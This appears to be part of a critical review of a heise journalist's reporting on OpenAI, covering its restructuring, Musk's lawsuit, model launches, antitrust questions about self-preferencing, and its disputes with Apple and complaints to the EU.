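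By 2026 the Foundation's share had fallen to about 22.5 percent and Microsoft's to 23.3 percent. Both shrank in nearly the same proportion, as one would expect when a company issues stock to new investors. The Foundation's holding has still gained value. At the $852 billion valuation that Fortune (2026) reported in June, it would be worth about $190 billion.

### Zuckerberg's objection

Weiß gives more space to criticism from Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, than to Musk's. She writes that Zuckerberg feared other start-ups would copy OpenAI. They would launch as charities so that their backers could claim tax relief, then convert if the business succeeded so that the backers could take the profits. (The English version has the backers "tax this massively as a charity", which must be a mistranslation of the German for deducting it from their taxes.) She doesn't mention that Zuckerberg's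 letter dated from 2024, before OpenAI had published its first plan, or that Meta competes with OpenAI.

The scheme doesn't fit OpenAI's history very well, because it requires the same people to get both tax relief and a claim on profits. Early donors such as Musk could deduct their gifts but received no shares. The investors who came in from 2019 bought a claim on profits in a for-profit subsidiary, and that purchase isn't deductible as a gift.

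A related worry, which is harder to dismiss, is that private investors might acquire something valuable that donations and tax relief helped to build, and pay less than it was worth. OpenAI says that its board took independent financial advice on the terms, but nobody can say with confidence whether a claim on all profits above the caps was worth nothing or trillions. This is why the attorneys general's power to demand compensation, which Weiß mentions only in passing, mattered so much. Any organisation that copied OpenAI would have to satisfy the same kind of officials, which took OpenAI almost a year.

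### Musk's lawsuit

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now has a competing company, xAI, sued in 2024, arguing that OpenAI had taken his donations for a charity and used them to build a business. Weiß wrote in September 2025 that he had tried to stop the restructuring in court and "failed with his rather absurd accusations".

In March 2025 the federal judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers denied Musk's motion to block the conversion before a trial, but she offered to hold that trial as early as the autumn, Fortune (2025) reported. She found that Musk hadn't shown he was likely to succeed, which he had to do to win an early order, because it "remains a toss-up" whether his gifts had created a charitable trust (assets legally bound to a charitable purpose), the threshold question in the case, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. She called the emails in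 evidence "highly suggestive". In May she dismissed some of his claims and let others proceed.

"Failed" was therefore premature, and "absurd" is hard to reconcile with the judge's view that the central question could be decided for either side. Weiß doesn't explain why she chose "absurd". She may have been thinking of Musk's own conduct, since the judge also saw evidence that he had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company himself. That would make him a hypocrite, but his claim could still be valid.

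The trial took place in Oakland in spring 2026. Musk had given OpenAI $38 million. His lawyer, Steven Molo, compared the company to a museum whose gift shop takes over and sells the Picassos. He confronted OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with an old journal entry in which Brockman had written that it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit and cut Musk out. OpenAI's lawyers replied that the donations had come without conditions (The Decoder, 2026). Musk wanted $150 billion redirected to a charitable trust and the for-profit structure undone (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

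On 18 May the jury found against Musk in less than two hours, without considering whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. He had three years to sue, and the two sides disputed when that period began. According to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), Musk said the breach was complete, or known to him, only when Microsoft's 2023 investment removed the caps on profit. OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that the for-profit had existed since 2019. The jurors decided that he had sued too late, including on his claim against Microsoft. Their verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it.

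Musk lost the case eight months after Weiß wrote that he had failed, but no court has ruled on whether his accusations were absurd. He announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, saying that the precedent would allow people "to loot charities", according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. Another of Weiß's colleagues, (ds), thought the appeal would be difficult because juries don't have to give reasons. The judge explained the difficulty better, saying that when the three years began was a question of fact and that plenty of evidence supported the jury's answer. The verdict stands, and there is no sign yet of a ruling from the Ninth Circuit.

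heise's *OpenAI aims for a swift IPO*, by (ds), predicted that OpenAI would use the time to go public. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing within weeks, but it remains privately held. If the listing goes ahead, the public will be able to buy shares with uncapped returns in a company whose directors are appointed by a charity.

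## ChatGPT, new products and OpenAI's market power

OpenAI has to earn its money from ChatGPT and related products, whatever its legal form. Weiß describes new models largely in OpenAI's own terms, but she is more critical in two 2025 articles about competition.

### Reports on new models

heise's *Medieval to true crime*, from about March 2025, is a typical launch report. It covers speech models that OpenAI offered to developers through its API, the interface by which other companies' software can use OpenAI's models. Weiß opens with the sample voices, among them a medieval knight and a surfer, and then explains two technical terms. She describes distillation as the transfer of knowledge from a large model to a smaller, more efficient one. That is correct: developers train the small model to reproduce the large one's output, so that it gains much of the same ability at a lower running cost.

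The English version explains reinforcement learning less well. It calls it "the confirmatory learning of a model", which doesn't explain the method and is probably a bad translation of the usual German term, *bestärkendes Lernen*. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a scoring rule rewards the better ones, and training makes similar answers more likely. For a transcription model, the rule could reward answers that closely match the spoken words.

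Weiß reports that the new models beat Whisper, OpenAI's older transcription tool, and makes clear that the claims about quality are the company's. She mentions an improved word error rate (the number of words a transcript gets wrong, omits or adds, divided by the number of words spoken) but gives no figure. A reader choosing a transcription tool would want that number, preferably for German. She mentions a demo page but reports no trial of her own. She also calls the new models GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which are the names of the older general-purpose models they were based on.

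heise's *GPT-5.1 is here*, from November 2025, is more informative because Weiß also writes about ChatGPT's users. The new model came in an "Instant" version and a "Thinking" version for harder problems, with an "Auto" setting to choose between them. She writes, as plain fact, that the chatbot "recognizes complex questions". Three months earlier the same mechanism had failed for part of GPT-5's first day, and Altman admitted that this had made the model seem much less capable.

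Weiß pays closer attention to the chatbot's tone. Many users disliked GPT-5 because it sounded colder than its predecessor, so OpenAI gave paying subscribers three months to switch and added personalities such as "nerdy" and "cynical". Some people believe they have a close relationship with ChatGPT, and Weiß writes bluntly in the article's introduction that OpenAI does not yet know how to deal with them. She bases this on the company's admission that it is still working out the best approach.

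Weiß doesn't discuss the commercial side of personalisation, which is that people will hesitate to give up a chatbot that has adapted to them. Fidji Simo, who was in charge of OpenAI's applications, wanted ChatGPT "to feel like yours". The later model GPT-5.5 Instant draws more heavily on earlier chats, files and Gmail, according to heise's *OpenAI improves the ChatGPT that almost everyone uses*, by (olb).

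Most of heise's reports on new GPT models are by Weiß's colleagues, and some of them give readers more help in judging the models. In heise's *GPT-5*, (hag) finds 5,000 hours of outside security testing rather little for such a complex model. (hag) also objects that companies in health care and finance were already using GPT-5 before anyone had evaluated it independently, and cites a study by the research organisation METR in which programmers worked 20 percent slower with AI tools. (hag) needed only some background reading to make these points. In heise's *GPT-5.2*, (fds) reports OpenAI's claim of 30 percent fewer errors together with the company's underlying error rates, 8.8 and 6.2 percent, so readers can see how many errors remain.

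OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Claims We’re in the ‘AGI Era’ With Release of GPT-6 Astra*, promoted it as the beginning of AGI. No (emw) report on the model has turned up.

### The comparison with Meta and Google

Weiß's April 2025 analysis discusses strategy rather than features. Its headline uses the term "self-preferencing", which means that a company uses one of its services to favour another of its own over competitors. For instance, a search engine might list its owner's shopping service above all others.

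Weiß begins with Meta, which bought Instagram and WhatsApp just before they became big. Zuckerberg had said that buying was better than competing, and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was now trying to undo purchases the government had once allowed. By her account, Google built almost everything itself and a court had still found it to be a monopolist, so either route can lead to a questionable monopoly.

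She argues that OpenAI is heading the same way. It has the most popular AI service and a real chance of taking business from Google's search engine, but its revenues are far too low. Yet it is planning a social network and developing hardware with Jony Ive, Apple's former chief designer, instead of concentrating on ChatGPT. She assumes the hardware will give ChatGPT preference. She concludes that the "good old days of market power" seem to be numbered, because the authorities in Washington and Brussels have turned against companies that want to offer everything.

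The contrast between Meta and Google is factually wrong. Google bought Android in 2005, YouTube in 2006 and the advertising company DoubleClick in 2008. DoubleClick's technology was central to the American case about Google's advertising business.

The headline also fits the American cases poorly. The FTC sued Meta over acquisitions, and the search case against Google was mainly about the billions it paid Apple and others to make its search engine the default on their devices. A better example would have been the European Commission's 2017 decision to fine Google €2.4 billion for placing its own shopping service above competing ones. The EU's highest court upheld the fine in September 2024.

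### When self-preferencing is unlawful

Companies are normally free to favour their own products. Under American law, a plaintiff has to prove that a company has monopoly power in a defined market and that it gained or kept this power by shutting out rivals rather than by offering something better. European law forbids the abuse of a dominant position. In the shopping case, the court stressed that favouring one's own service is an abuse only if it departs from normal competition and could harm competition.

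The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) is stricter. The Commission designates certain very large companies as "gatekeepers", and they may not rank their own services above those of others, whether or not anyone can prove harm in the particular case. In April 2025 there were seven gatekeepers, including Meta, Apple, Microsoft and Google's parent company, but not OpenAI. (Weiß also cites the EU's Digital Services Act as a law against market power, but it deals mainly with illegal content and platforms' duties to their users.)

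OpenAI almost certainly didn't meet the American or the general European test when Weiß wrote. ChatGPT was popular, but users could easily switch to a competitor's chatbot, and OpenAI had no device or social network of its own to favour. Weiß never says that OpenAI broke the law. But she writes that Meta and Google are in court for "similar behavior", though OpenAI had only announced or considered the products in question at the time.

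The question of OpenAI's dominance has since become harder to dismiss. In November 2025, Weiß reported that ChatGPT had 800 million users, and by the time of GPT-5.5 Instant it had more than 900 million weekly users. Musk's company xAI has accused Apple of giving ChatGPT a monopoly on users' prompts by building it into the iPhone. OpenAI calls the claim "baseless", according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI mocks Musk’s math in suit over iPhone/ChatGPT integration* (2025).

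The analysis holds up better as a description of OpenAI's strategy. In October 2025 the company released Atlas, a browser with ChatGPT built in. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) describes the browser as the place where "all of your work, tools, and context come together". Google has the same good reason to want people to use Chrome. Weiß's colleague (mho) pointed out in heise's *A browser for ChatGPT* that Atlas put OpenAI in direct competition with Google in another field. Atlas runs on Chromium, Google's browser engine, so OpenAI still depended on Google.

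### How the cases against Google and Meta ended

Weiß was writing before the most important decisions in the Google search case. Judge Amit Mehta had ruled in August 2024 that Google illegally maintained its monopoly in search, and the government wanted him to make Google sell Chrome. In September 2025 he refused, but he banned exclusive contracts for Google's search engine and its AI assistant and ordered the company to share some search data with competitors. Mehta wrote that generative AI had changed the course of the case because Google now faced serious new challengers. ChatGPT's success therefore helped Google keep Chrome. Both sides appealed in early 2026.

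Meta won its antitrust case in November 2025, when Judge James Boasberg found that the FTC had failed to prove that Meta still had a monopoly, since TikTok and YouTube competed for the same users. Meta kept Instagram and WhatsApp, and the FTC appealed in January 2026.

If anything, the good old days have lasted longer than Weiß expected, at least in the United States. The pressure has been more consistent in Europe, where the Commission fined Google another €2.95 billion in September 2025 for favouring its own advertising technology. That case fits her headline better than either of the American cases she chose.

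### The social network and the device

Sora, an app for sharing short AI-generated videos that OpenAI released in September 2025, was the nearest thing to the planned social network. The company hoped to win some of the attention, and potentially the advertising money, that short videos bring to TikTok, YouTube and Meta, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *OpenAI shutting down Sora* (2026). The app went viral but alarmed Hollywood. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would shut the app down.

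Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reports that OpenAI wanted to simplify its product range. A partnership with Disney that would have let OpenAI use characters such as Mickey Mouse also ended. A spokesperson quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026) mentioned the growing demand for computing power and said the research team would now work on simulations for robotics. Weiß had asked why a company with weak revenues was reaching for more instead of building on its strongest service, and in this case OpenAI eventually came to a similar view.

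OpenAI has continued working on the hardware. Weiß reported on it as early as autumn 2024, in *Sam Altman and Jony Ive are working on a new AI device*, when little was known beyond the plan to raise about a billion dollars and the hope of something less disruptive than the iPhone. With few details available, she included Ive's lightsaber for *Star Wars* and a $2,000 jacket. She also misspelled his design firm, LoveFrom, as "LoveForm".

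In May 2025, a month after her analysis, OpenAI announced that it was buying Ive's start-up, io Products, for $6.5 billion. In *Sam Altman and Jony Ive formed a dream team to reinvent hardware*, Forlini and Herrera (2026) describe a team of more than 400 people and, citing Bloomberg, a device like a home speaker with moving parts. They also support Weiß's suspicion about the motive, writing that OpenAI no longer clearly has the best models and that hardware could lock customers in even if its models are no better than anyone else's. As of July 2026, OpenAI planned to unveil the device that year and sell it in 2027, according to Mendes's *OpenAI hardware timeline unchanged after Apple lawsuit* (2026).

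Apple sued that month, accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets through former Apple employees. OpenAI replied in *Apple is getting this wrong* (2026) that it neither has nor wants such secrets. Mendes (2026) reports in *OpenAI agrees not to use alleged Apple trade secrets amid ongoing lawsuit* that OpenAI "voluntarily agreed" in October not to use the alleged secrets while the case continues. Apple says that OpenAI "has already been ordered" to stop. Both could be true, because courts often turn such agreements into orders.

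In November 2026 OpenAI countersued Apple. *OpenAI Countersues Apple* (Tsai, 2026) collects press reports on OpenAI's claims that Apple unlawfully pressured suppliers not to work with OpenAI and used employment restrictions to keep engineers away from it. Apple calls the countersuit an attempt to distract from Apple's own case against OpenAI. If OpenAI can prove the pressure on suppliers, then in hardware it is the target of the conduct that Weiß feared from it.

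OpenAI has also adopted advertising, the business model that made Google and Meta rich. WinFuture's *Werbung in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that ads came to the free version of ChatGPT in Germany in August 2026, and that users who don't want them must pay or accept considerable restrictions.

### OpenAI's complaint to the EU

OpenAI had already presented itself as a victim in September 2025, when it met staff of the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, and complained about the advantages of Google, Microsoft and Apple. Weiß reported in October 2025, citing Bloomberg's account of the meeting notes, that OpenAI objected to how large platforms retain customers and called access to important data essential for competition in AI.

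She grants that the established companies, Google above all, hold a great deal of data. But she replies that OpenAI itself uses whatever data it can get, including copyrighted works, and tries to keep people on its platform with the Sora video feed and a checkout for shopping inside ChatGPT. In her view, the whole industry is chasing the same "holy tech grail", a single service that meets every digital need, and she cites Musk's plans for X and Meta's virtual world, the metaverse, as other attempts.

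The charge of hypocrisy is fair, but it doesn't answer the complaint. A checkout gives people a reason to stay with ChatGPT but doesn't stop them from using another chatbot. Google and Apple control the operating systems of nearly all smartphones and can decide how well a competitor's assistant works on them. Competition law prohibits dominant companies from doing some things that newcomers may do.

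OpenAI also had evidence for its complaint about data. In April 2025 Nick Turley, one of its managers, testified in the American search case that Google had refused to let ChatGPT use its search technology. He added that OpenAI would be interested in buying Chrome if Google had to sell it, so the company had a lot to gain from tough regulators.

The Commission has since taken up several of these issues. In December 2025 it began investigating whether Google was using publishers' content and YouTube videos for its own AI on unfair terms while barring competing developers from training on YouTube videos. That month it also began investigating Meta's plan to bar other companies' chatbots from WhatsApp while keeping its own assistant there. In January 2026 it started proceedings to specify how Google must share search data under the DMA, including whether AI chatbot providers are entitled to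 it. The Commission did not necessarily take these steps because of OpenAI's meeting, since many others had complained about the same companies.

Weiß finds it "astonishing" that OpenAI named Microsoft, its close partner and financier, and explains that disputes over the partnership were turning the two into competitors. Microsoft had already listed OpenAI as a competitor in its annual report in 2024, and both companies sell AI assistants to businesses.

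Weiß adds a rumour that OpenAI had a "battle plan" to accuse Microsoft of unfair competition if Microsoft refused to accept the restructuring. This would make the complaint in Brussels look like a bargaining move, at least against Microsoft. But the two companies had announced a preliminary agreement on 11 September, which Weiß doesn't mention, so the threat was probably out of date by October.
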